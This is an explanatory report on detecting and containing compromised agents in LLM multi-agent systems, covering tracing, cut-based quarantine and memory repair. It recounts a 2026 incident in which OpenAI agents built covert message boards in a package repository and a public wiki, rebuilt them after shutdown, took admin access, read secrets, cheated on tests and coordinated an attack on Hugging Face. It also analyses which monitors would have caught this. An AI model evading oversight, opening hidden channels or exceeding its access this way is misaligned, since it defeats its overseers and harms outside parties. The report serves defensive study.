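In the tests, some agents pushed false answers, carried false memories or passed on instructions to misuse tools. In randomly connected teams running on GPT-4o-mini, 29% of agents gave wrong answers to commonsense questions before they exchanged messages. After three rounds of conversation, the figure was 54% without G-Safeguard and still 29% with it. The program was trained on teams of eight but also worked in much larger ones. With 80 agents, it reduced the share that misbehaved after three rounds from 23% to 2%.

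Cutting links did not always help. When teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts. In the star layout, for example, 25% of agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard and 17% without it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will already be compromised by the time the program identifies an attacker. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, measured the effect of those agents. When they dealt with the original attackers but not the agents those attackers had persuaded, tool attacks succeeded 30% more often after three rounds, and false-memory attacks 11% more often, than when they dealt with both groups.

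Their own system keeps the links open. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a healthy agent, and a language model removes harmful content from the replies of agents that the attackers have persuaded. Without a defense, tool attacks affected 68% of agents in teams running GPT-4o-mini, compared with 13% under G-Safeguard and 2% under this method. The comparison supports treating persuaded agents as a source of spread, but the method also depends on a model that can recognize the harmful content.

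Another test applied G-Safeguard to a simulated film-recommendation service in which some agents represented users and others represented films. According to *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), G-Safeguard reduced the spread among user agents in every network tested, but gave film agents almost no protection in the sparsest networks. An operator should check the results for each kind of agent separately, because an average could hide an unprotected group.

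### Tracing the bad output

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, stops only what the bad output has reached, so it needs a provenance record. A program on each computer handles every message, file read and outside action for the agents there, and logs these events in order. A central coordinator combines the logs. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock assumes the agent used everything it received.

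When an alert flags an output, Airlock follows the record forward. A task becomes tainted if it used the flagged output, or the output of another task that was already tainted at the time. If the planner reads the bad calendar entry at 9:00 and a worker reads the resulting plan at 9:05, the worker's task is tainted. A task that used the planner's earlier, correct plan at 8:55 is not tainted, even though it also depended on the planner.

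Airlock can then contain the fault in two ways. By default, it applies full quarantine, which pauses the tainted tasks, withdraws their permission to send or act, and holds their undelivered output. The alternative is an optimized cut, which may leave tainted agents running but blocks every route from them to a protected action. The operator chooses the protected actions beforehand.

At the late alert in the smart-home service, full quarantine and the optimized cut both prevented all 13 wrong lamp commands, and the unrelated automation agent sent all 10 of its own commands. Cutting the planner's links, as G-Safeguard would, let 11 wrong commands through. Full quarantine silenced the assistant. The optimized cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so it kept answering questions, but none of its answers after the alert counted as correct because its memory contained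 the faulty schedule. An operator who considers wrong answers harmful would have to guard against them as well as wrong lamp commands, and either method would then silence the assistant.

When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule kept all 45 answers correct, whereas each Airlock method kept an average of nine correct. Tracing is valuable once the output has spread, but blocking a bad file is the better choice if an operator catches it before anyone opens it.

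### Finding the cheapest cut

To choose an optimized cut, Airlock draws a network of current tasks, waiting messages and the actions that each agent may take next. It has a set of switches, such as pausing a task, holding a message or withdrawing a permission. Each switch *a* blocks certain links and has a cost c(a), an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock looks for the set of switches C that

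minimizes Σ c(a) over all *a* in C, with no route left from tainted work to a protected action.

This is a minimum-cut problem with an added time limit. A switch counts as blocking a link only if

t + 50 ms + L < d

where t is the current time, L is the time allowed for the switch to take effect (400 ms by default), and d is the earliest time at which the fault could pass through the link. With the default settings, a switch therefore doesn't count against a lamp command due in 300 ms.

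A small case is easy to work by hand. Suppose a bad plan has reached an assistant that answers visitors' questions, controls lamps and sends text to a sign agent. A copy of the plan is also waiting in the sign agent's inbox. Lamp commands and signs are protected actions, but answers are not. The fault can do harm by three routes:

- **Route A:** from the assistant to the lamps
- **Route B:** from the assistant through the sign agent to the signs
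- **Route C:** from the waiting plan through the sign agent to the signs

| Switch | Routes it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the assistant's lamp permission | A | 1 |
| Block the assistant's messages to the sign agent | B | 1 |
| Hold the waiting plan | C | 1 |
| Withdraw the sign agent's permission to post | B and C | 4 |
| Pause the assistant | A and B | 5 |
| Lock the lamps for every agent | A | 5 |

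The minimum cut withdraws the lamp permission, blocks the messages and holds the plan. Its total weight is 3, compared with 5 for withdrawing both agents' permissions and 6 for pausing the assistant while holding the plan. With the minimum cut, the assistant can still answer questions and the sign agent can still post signs for healthy agents.

Now suppose a wrong lamp command is due in one second. Withdrawing the lamp permission takes two seconds, which is too slow to stop it, but the other switches take less than half a second. The cut with the lowest total is then to pause the assistant and hold the plan, for a total of 6. Locking the lamps, blocking the messages and holding the plan would total 7.

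For larger networks, Airlock treats costs as the capacities of pipes. The greatest flow that can pass from tainted work to protected actions equals the cost of the lowest-cost cut, and standard algorithms find both quickly. This method works when each switch affects links at only one agent and the switches at that agent are either nested or separate. Pausing an agent and withdrawing one of its permissions are nested, for example, because the pause blocks everything the withdrawal would. A switch that affects several agents, such as withdrawing a shared credential, can make the problem much harder. Airlock then tries combinations of those switches or uses a general optimization program. In the main tests, finding a cut took about a tenth of a second.

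### Fence, then prune

Agents keep working while Airlock calculates a cut and sends its commands, so in the small example, the assistant might send the sign agent another message just before the block takes effect. Airlock therefore stops more than it needs to at first, then releases whatever turns out to be safe.

When an alert arrives, Airlock applies the cut and holds new output from everything the fault could still reach. If a harmful action is due very soon, it also temporarily holds everything at the edge of the tainted area, which is called the fence. Airlock then waits until every computer involved has confirmed its switches and the coordinator has read that computer's log up to the moment of confirmation.

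If the updated record shows that no route to a protected action remains, Airlock can prune by recalculating the minimum cut and releasing the temporary holds it no longer needs. If part of a log is missing, Airlock releases no holds. In the example, the sign agent might have to wait while Airlock checks for late messages from the assistant. If Airlock found one, it would hold that message and let the sign agent continue.

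Confirming the fence took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests, and no tainted task carried out a protected action afterward. Harmful actions can still get through before then. When Zhan and colleagues left the holds on new output out of a simplified model of the system, harmful actions got past the confirmed fence in 31 of 400 runs.

The time limit mattered less often, and only when the researchers delayed commands by four seconds. With that delay, a cut that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the normal cut did so in none.

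### How the choices compare

In their main comparison, Zhan and colleagues gave every method the same alert, which correctly named the faulty output. Each of the 54 runs had seven agents spread over three sites. The agents were simple programs that followed fixed plans, rather than language models, so that every method faced the same fault.

| What the operator stops | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Median healthy work kept |
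|---|---|---|
| The source's faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| The source's future links | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| The source's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Everything downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Every protected action, by any agent | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Everything tainted (full quarantine) | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Routes to protected actions (optimized cut) | 54 of 54 | 100% |

The last column counts healthy work that was at risk but that agents finished without redoing. The row for future links covers only how G-Safeguard cuts links, because the researchers supplied the alert.

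Most of the benefit came from tracing rather than finding the exact minimum cut. A simpler version that held tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agents also prevented every harmful action and kept a median of 94% of healthy work. It sent a median of 7 control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the optimized cut. A method that repeatedly chose the switch with the lowest penalty per blocked link matched the exact cut on both measures.

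The gap between full quarantine and the optimized cut is also less certain than the medians suggest. Across 48 matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. In five of the 16 combinations of workflow and alert time, the cut kept at least five points more work, and in two it kept at least five points less.

The cut had a much larger advantage in one test of heavy spread, where the tainted tasks also took actions outside the plan and started new tasks. Both methods prevented every harmful action after the alert in all ten runs, but full quarantine kept 54% of healthy work and the optimized cut kept 100%. The test used only one workflow. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with various amounts of spread, the cut prevented harm slightly more often than quarantine but kept slightly less work. Full quarantine is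 therefore a reasonable default, but an operator has a reason to use the cut when tainted agents also provide a service that people need.

One such case occurred in a test with live language models in the four-room smart home. Neither full quarantine nor the optimized cut allowed any wrong command or announcement after the alert, with any of the six sets of models. When the planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. With the optimized cut, the assistant correctly answered all but the question about the corrupted room.

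### Controls in existing agent software

Zhan and colleagues also tested the built-in controls of two widely used systems. A2A, a protocol introduced by Google that lets agents hand tasks to one another, can cancel an agent's tasks. Canceling the faulty agent's tasks prevented harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. Blocking its output prevented them in none, because other agents had already read it. Canceling all tasks prevented them in all 42 but lost all the healthy work. In the same runs, both Airlock methods prevented every harmful action after the alert.

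LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, can either cancel a workflow or block the faulty step and resume. Canceling prevented harmful actions in all 18 runs but kept no healthy work, while blocking and resuming succeeded in 6.

LangGraph can also return a workflow to a checkpoint saved before the fault and run it again. This succeeded in all 18 runs, but only 16% of healthy work was kept without a rerun, and agents repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. Repeating a payment does harm, unlike repeating a lamp command, so an operator should check which actions have already happened before going back to a checkpoint.

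### What Airlock needs in order to work

In most of these tests, Airlock didn't have to find the fault. Its detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its authority or time allowance, typically in about 0.2 seconds. A meeting at the wrong hour exceeds neither limit, so another monitor or a person would have to detect it.

An alert may also point to a symptom instead of the source. Airlock can search the record backward for possible sources, but with a single alert it ranks the symptom first. When the researchers started the optimized cut from the symptom, it prevented further harm in 9 of 12 runs. It failed in all three runs in which a faulty plan had fed several branches, because it contained the harm only in the branch with the symptom. An operator who isn't sure of the source could start the trace from every plausible source, though this would stop more work.

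The agents in these tests made mistakes or exceeded their instructions, but they did not try to evade Airlock. All their messages, file reads and outside actions also had to pass through its programs. If two containers can exchange data over a shared network, as in the mini-SWE-agent test, Airlock will not record the exchange, so the trace will stop too early. Agents that look for new channels pose the same problem.

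The central log is a bottleneck in larger systems. The researchers spread 63 agents over as many as 63 simulated sites on two computers. At 63 sites, the log typically ran 52 to 91 seconds behind events. In the smart-home service, the first preventable lamp command was due only 7.6 seconds after the alert, so a delay that long would make the trace useless there. Airlock didn't confirm a fence in any of the 22 runs with 16, 32 or 63 sites. It correctly kept its holds in place, but 21 of the 22 runs still had a harmful action after the alert. Splitting the log among several coordinators might help, but the researchers haven't tested that.

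Tracing can also stop too much, because an agent may read something without relying on it. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, a reviewer received an outdated version three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 posts on the agents' shared board as tainted. When an agent opened a tainted file to repair it, Airlock treated that agent as newly exposed, and it recalculated its cut 23 times during the repair. An operator therefore needs a way to declare a repaired file clean.

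The estimates of lost work used to choose the optimized cut were also poor. They had almost no correlation (0.13) with the work that the runs actually lost, partly because they assigned no loss to withdrawing a permission from an idle agent, even when that agent had tasks to do later. Including future work in the estimates raised the correlation to 0.7 in a check on past data. Bad estimates can make a cut more disruptive than necessary but not less safe, because every cut must still block all the routes.

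### Cleaning memory and files before reconnection

Airlock blocks harmful actions but doesn't repair what agents remember. In all 55 late-alert runs of the smart-home service, the assistant had already stored the faulty schedule, and it gave no correct answers after the alert under any method. If an operator then restored its lamp permission, the wrong commands could start again.

Deleting the original bad record is not enough, because an agent may have used it to write a summary, a plan or a reusable procedure. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems for agents by deleting, correcting or replacing stored information. Afterward, 70 to 94% of the affected items were still available to the agents, and more than 92% of their later actions used information that was no longer valid.

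Zhao and colleagues propose withdrawing a bad record and everything derived from it before repairing any of it. Suppose a planner has stored the wrong time for a workshop, a summary based on that time and a plan based on the summary. The operator withdraws all three and corrects the time. The software then writes a new summary, checks it and uses it to write a new plan. If it can't produce a valid summary, the plan stays withdrawn too.

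Their software also uses a minimum cut to decide which items are worth rebuilding. It weighs the value of each item against the resources needed to repair it, and it can choose an item only if it also chooses everything the item depends on. With a complete provenance record, no outdated item stayed in use. But the software often couldn't produce valid replacements. After corrections, it restored 45% of the items it had marked for repair in one set of tests and 33% in the other. After deletions, it restored 22% and 5%. An operator is therefore likely to lose some stored work even when the record is complete.

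An agent can also give the right answer while its memory is still faulty. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted bad memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. They identified the bad memories for their repair software, which deleted them, traced what depended on them, and kept conclusions that also had an unaffected source. The software then reran the steps needed for a new answer.

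This corrected the answer in 85% of tasks. But when the researchers asked the last question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory, the error returned in 27% of the corrected tasks. For outdated memories, it returned in 78%. Rerunning about three quarters of all steps lowered the overall return rate to 7%, but took 24 calls to the model per task instead of about 6. Wiping the whole memory corrected only 41% of tasks and destroyed every healthy memory, and the error still returned in 20% of the corrected tasks.

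Before reconnecting an agent, an operator should therefore have it repeat the task that went wrong, in a fresh session with outside actions still blocked. A correct answer in the session where the agent was repaired is weaker evidence that the repair worked.

The order of reconnection matters too, because a clean agent can pick up the fault again from one that is still affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding memories, search indexes, add-ons and startup files from protected copies known to be good. It also recommends keeping restored agents from synchronizing with contaminated ones, and replacing credentials before restoring network and messaging access in stages. This advice comes from an analysis of possible attacks rather than a test of recovery.

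In the calendar example, the operator would correct the entry, rebuild the planner's stored plan, and remove the old plan from the workers' memories and inboxes. The operator would also cancel the lamp schedules already set for 4 p.m., because those would run even if every agent had the right time. The operator could then ask each worker when its room should be ready, and restore lamp permissions to those that answered 2 p.m.

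## When agents rebuild a channel that was cut

Unlike the agents in the Airlock tests, agents at OpenAI looked for ways around their controls in the summer of 2026. OpenAI shut down a message board that its agents had set up inside a software repository. Within three days, other agents built a new board in the same place, and they later used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

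Two reports published on August 26 cover the incident in detail. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which gives the company's account and a timeline. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

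### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI's agents often needed to install software packages while they trained or took tests. To avoid giving them direct internet access, OpenAI ran an internal package repository on a product called Artifactory. The agents worked in separate containers with divided networks, but they shared the repository and, in many cases, a single login.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it saved a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents came across notes like this and began to leave their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. By May 26, agents had used information from this message board to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board.

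On June 27, a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also saw that the agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents kept using the repository heavily for another week, until their traffic took it down late on July 4.

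### The first cut

While investigating the outage on July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository. They took the repository offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt repository came online early on July 6 without the old messages. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Its cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

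This cut came 54 days after the first note. Responders had correctly identified the board eight days before the cut, so faster detection alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers a talk by two of the company's researchers. Forlini (2026), covering the same talk in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, described the July action as a response to the agents' messages. But according to OpenAI's later report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not yet aware of the board or its significance. If so, OpenAI closed the board mainly as a side effect of repairing a security breach, which would explain why the repair didn't address the agents' communication.

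### A second board within a day

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began on the evening of July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were again leaving messages in the repository, this time as the names of folders they created. Creating a folder required only the access an agent needed to install packages, so revoking the shared login had not prevented it.

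These were new runs, and OpenAI says it had erased the old messages, so the new agents had no record of the first board. They reinvented it more than once. Some agents communicated by requesting web pages with made-up names, which the repository then stored. About five hours later, another agent that didn't know about this started the folder-name board that became the main one. Agents also put messages in the descriptive fields attached to stored items and passed files to each other through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication inside the repository, but an operator who closed only that board would have left several other channels open.

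The main board grew quickly:

| Time since the first message | Agents that had posted | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 messages |
| 5 days | About 1,200 | More than 70,000 messages and files |

About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The number of agents grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. Over the next three hours, the doubling time lengthened to almost six hours. This curve can't be used to estimate R because some agents found the board while searching the repository on their own, and OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11.

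The agents' knowledge outlasted individual runs. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Containers sometimes reset and wiped an agent's recent memory, so some agents kept backups of their notes on the board. Restarting or removing a single agent would have achieved little while the board stayed open.

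### What drew agents to the board, and what spread there

The incident involved both a common cause and contagion, and the evidence for each concerns a different stage.

Many agents went looking for help because they were stuck on tasks that no model has ever solved. These make up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but according to OpenAI they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks can't be solved in the intended way. An agent stuck on one had a reason to try everything it could, and the repository was one of the few things within reach. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

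About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while the first board existed. In one of the model's training runs, OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the tests. Erasing the first board's messages could not undo what the model had learned while the board existed.

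Contagion better explains the attack. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% joined it. The timing is stronger evidence than the percentage. Only about 20% were involved until the morning of July 11, when one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. After reading the post, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, although their tasks and model had not changed since the day before.

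One agent gave both reasons when it decided to continue an attack it knew was out of bounds: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Operators can't apply the 90% adoption rate elsewhere, because these agents had read many messages over several hours and most were already cooperating to cheat on the test. The investigators chose transcripts from agents that had been in contact with the board, so they had no comparison group. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They expect some of its errors remain in their findings.

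Cutting the board before July 11 would probably have kept most of the 700 agents out of the attack, because they learned about the target and the method on the board. But the stuck agents would still have had a task they couldn't solve, so they would probably have kept probing the repository. The events of July 8 suggest that some would soon have found another way to communicate.

### The second cut

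The attack ended before OpenAI acted again. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some reported on the board that their stolen credentials had stopped working, and at least one decided to wait for access to return.

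The board itself stayed open. Agents that started later found it and copied its practices, such as signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache, where anyone on the system could read them without logging in. They used these to regain administrator access.

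A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19, and at 5:37 p.m. responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, OpenAI went much further:

- It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created.
- It blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
- It denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment.
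- It blocked the environment's access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from it completely.

By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on July 29. On July 25, it halted all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and any models derived from it.

Each interruption removed something different:

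| Date | What it removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | The first board, the shared login and the known flaws | The trained model, the unsolved tasks and a repository where agents could still create folders |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the attack's coordinators | The second board and everything stored on it |
| July 13 | The agents' access to Hugging Face | The second board, and keys in the cache |
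| July 20 | The second board, the repository, the test and outbound access | The model, until OpenAI shut it down over the following days |

The July 5–6 cut closed a channel but left agents' reasons for building one in place. The July 20 cut removed the channel, the repository where agents had built it, and the tasks that had led them there. Neither report describes a third board in the repository afterward, but agents had little opportunity to build one without the repository or ExploitGym runs. OpenAI made so many changes at once that it's impossible to tell from the outcome which were necessary.

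### Would a rate limit have caught it?

The published counts are more than 70,000 messages and files from 1,200 agents, or roughly 58 per agent. Over the period of about 121 hours, the average agent posted something about once every two hours.

The repository handled far more traffic than that, because agents had to split each file into pieces small enough to fit in folder names. The raw record of the main board contains about 1.2 million entries. About 1.1 million of them date from the same five days, and most are fragments of files. An average file took up about 190 entries. A limiter would therefore have seen very different numbers depending on what it counted:

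| What the limiter counts | Average per agent | Average per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the first three hours | 22 | 7 |
| Messages and whole files over five days | 58 | 0.5 |
| All entries over five days | 930 | 8 |

All of these averages were far below the default limits in Microsoft's toolkit. A bucket that holds ten tokens and regains one a minute would have been slightly more useful. It would rarely have delayed messages such as questions and assignments at these rates, but an average file would have taken three hours to upload, which would have made it harder for agents to share tools. A virus throttle would have done even less, since every message went to the same familiar destination.

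This calculation has several weaknesses. Many agents were active for much less than five days, and one that posted its 58 items in a single day would have averaged more than two an hour. Coordinators posted far more than most. The counts also cover only the main board and leave out reading and package installation, which a limiter on the repository might also count. Neither report gives the rate of normal requests, so we can't tell from them which threshold would have distinguished the board's traffic from ordinary work.

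Even a strict cap on posts would have done little to limit exposure, because an agent could read the whole board by listing its folders. By the evening of July 9, that list was already 14 megabytes long. A few posts also had an outsized effect, such as the one that drew hundreds of agents into the attack.

Total traffic might have been a better signal. By July 20, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, but only 1.2 million were messages. From a sample, Wijk and colleagues believe that more than 90% of the others came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. If all 20 million entries date from after the rebuild on July 6, agents added about 1.4 million a day. A circuit breaker triggered by total traffic might have cut the channel before the attack. The outage on July 4 had a similar effect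 by accident, since it stopped the traffic and led to the investigation that the June alert had failed to prompt.

Monitoring the kind of request agents made could have given an earlier warning than counting requests. Agents installing packages have little reason to create folders whose names contain questions to other agents, so an alert on such names could have gone off at the first message, however slowly the agents posted. But it would have missed the messages that agents hid in page requests and descriptive fields. An operator would need a rule for each route, including routes that no agent has used yet.

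### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's plan covers the network, the response to alerts and the models. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service that some of them need. They must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. This last change is the most relevant to the two boards, because both were inside a service that OpenAI had deliberately provided.

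For alerts, the company is expanding its use of monitors that examine a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It has set two time targets:

1. Staff should receive a notification within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
2. If the teams that receive a page can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

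OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and on tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. New rules for escalating incidents will include unauthorized coordination between agents as a possible trigger.

The second target makes pausing the default when people are unsure. On June 27, responders knew about the board and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

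On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented that. However, the alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute targets only for its reasoning monitors.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The main board was already more than two days old when the breach began, so that warning could still have come after the board had been running for a day. By then, an operator would have had to deal with far more than the first few agents, since at its initial growth rate the board had about four agents after one hour and 53 after three.

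Other remedies act on the models themselves. OpenAI plans to discourage this behavior during training and to train agents to resist messages from unverified sources. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its public products in early experiments, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A change like that still helps if agents find a channel that nobody knew about.

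Another option would be to drop the unsolved tasks from the test. That would remove much of the agents' reason to look for help, but it can be hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one, and a test of a model's highest abilities needs very difficult tasks.

### The German wiki

OpenAI agents had also used a public website as a message board that spring. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public wikis. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language site for software developers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) cites two counts of the wiki edits, more than 15,000 from Reuters and roughly 17,000 from the researchers.

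The agents had to answer timed series of questions by looking things up online. Their web access was supposed to be read-only, but they found a way to post through it. They made their first successful edit to DSEWiki on May 24, and from mid-June they used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions. On June 20, one agent posted a trick for getting past the network limits, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

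The site's administrator tried to stop the posts by deleting pages. On June 19, an agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The administrator could remove the agents' writing but had no control over the agents or their network access, and the posting continued.

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The next day, the agents abruptly stopped posting, after doing so on 26 of the previous 30 days. They returned only on July 1 and 2. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI probably stepped in. If so, the agents' operator took about a day to stop the posting, which the wiki's administrator had been unable to do. But the evidence comes from the wiki's records, which don't show whether OpenAI blocked the route, changed the task or ended the runs.

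On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company also admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that the events on the wiki closely paralleled those that led to the Hugging Face attack.

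The wiki received visits from thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI on June 26, one day before the company's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. So some people at OpenAI had probably seen one unauthorized message board by the time their colleagues dismissed the other. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the two groups had spoken.

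## What the limits cost in legitimate work, and how to set them

When OpenAI closed the second message board in July 2026, it denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment, whether or not its agents had used the board. A company can accept that for a few days during an emergency. If a limit stays in place, it keeps interfering with legitimate work, so an operator needs to know how much work it stops and whether the protection is worth that loss.

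### Five costs

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Delay | Compare how long whole jobs take with and without the limit, including the slowest ones |
| Unfinished tasks | Count the healthy tasks that miss their deadline or stop |
| Repeated work | Count the tasks that agents run again and the outside actions they repeat |
| Lost cross-checking | Plant known errors and count how many other agents catch |
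| Missing warnings | Send test warnings and record how many arrive, and when |

The delay a limiter adds depends on how the work is arranged. If the limiter holds every message for five minutes, a job that passes through six agents in turn takes 25 minutes longer. If an orchestrator gives the same job to six workers at once, the job takes about ten minutes longer, five for the assignments and five for the results.

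An operator can measure the share of healthy work that agents finish without redoing it, as Zhan and colleagues did for Airlock, so that repeated work doesn't count as a success.

Losing a message can do far more harm than delaying one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. In the 15,882 runs where the fault reached its target, 80% of tasks failed. Some of those tasks might have failed anyway, but the differences between teams show how much the missing information mattered. Flat teams succeeded in 53% of runs with a fault, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in sequence or in a hierarchy.

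The flat teams did better mainly because information often had a second route to the agent that needed it. On administrative tasks, they succeeded at least 94% of the time even when evidence never reached the agent that had to check it or make the decision. The other teams always failed in that case, although they succeeded in 35 to 76% of runs when the lost message was a tool result. An operator who has to cut something should therefore cut the evidence going to checkers last. However, the spare routes also give a bad output more ways to spread, as in Xie and colleagues' mesh.

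About 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, rising to 76% when only part of a message was missing. A limiter should therefore hold or reject whole messages and tell the recipient that something is missing. If it strips a suspicious attachment and delivers the rest, the recipient is likely to give a confident answer based on incomplete evidence.

Operators can sometimes cut links between agents without losing the benefit of cross-checking. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that communication lets agents critique one another but also makes their failures interdependent. It cites research in which agents debated over fewer links without losing accuracy, and evidence that debate doesn't consistently outperform a simple vote. Agents can vote without reading one another's answers, so an operator could replace a debate with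 a vote during an outbreak, though the vote would still miss errors that the agents share.

### Making the recipients resistant

Most of the tools described so far act on the channel, and a few clean or replace affected agents. An operator can also try to make agents less likely to act on bad output they receive. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works and how much it reduces cooperation.

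Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A manager coordinated specialists in areas such as literature review, data analysis and robotics. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction that would cause an explosion if the laboratory robot carried it out. They wrote 12 versions of the instruction, most of which claimed to be urgent and told the agent to inform the others. The agents often rewrote the instruction as they passed it on, so the spread didn't depend on exact copying.

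The researchers tested four defenses, each applied to every agent:

- **Passive instructions** told agents to watch for attempts to manipulate them.
- **Active instructions** also told them to alert the other agents.
- **Passive vaccines** were false memories in which the agent had received a harmful request and ignored it.
- **Active vaccines** were false memories in which the agent had refused and warned a colleague. In one, the manager seemed to want the laboratory's microscopes sent to an unknown address.

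None of the memories mentioned explosions. The researchers ran each defense 36 times with each of five OpenAI models, all from 2024. They measured cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and counting how many the agents accepted.

| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
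| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

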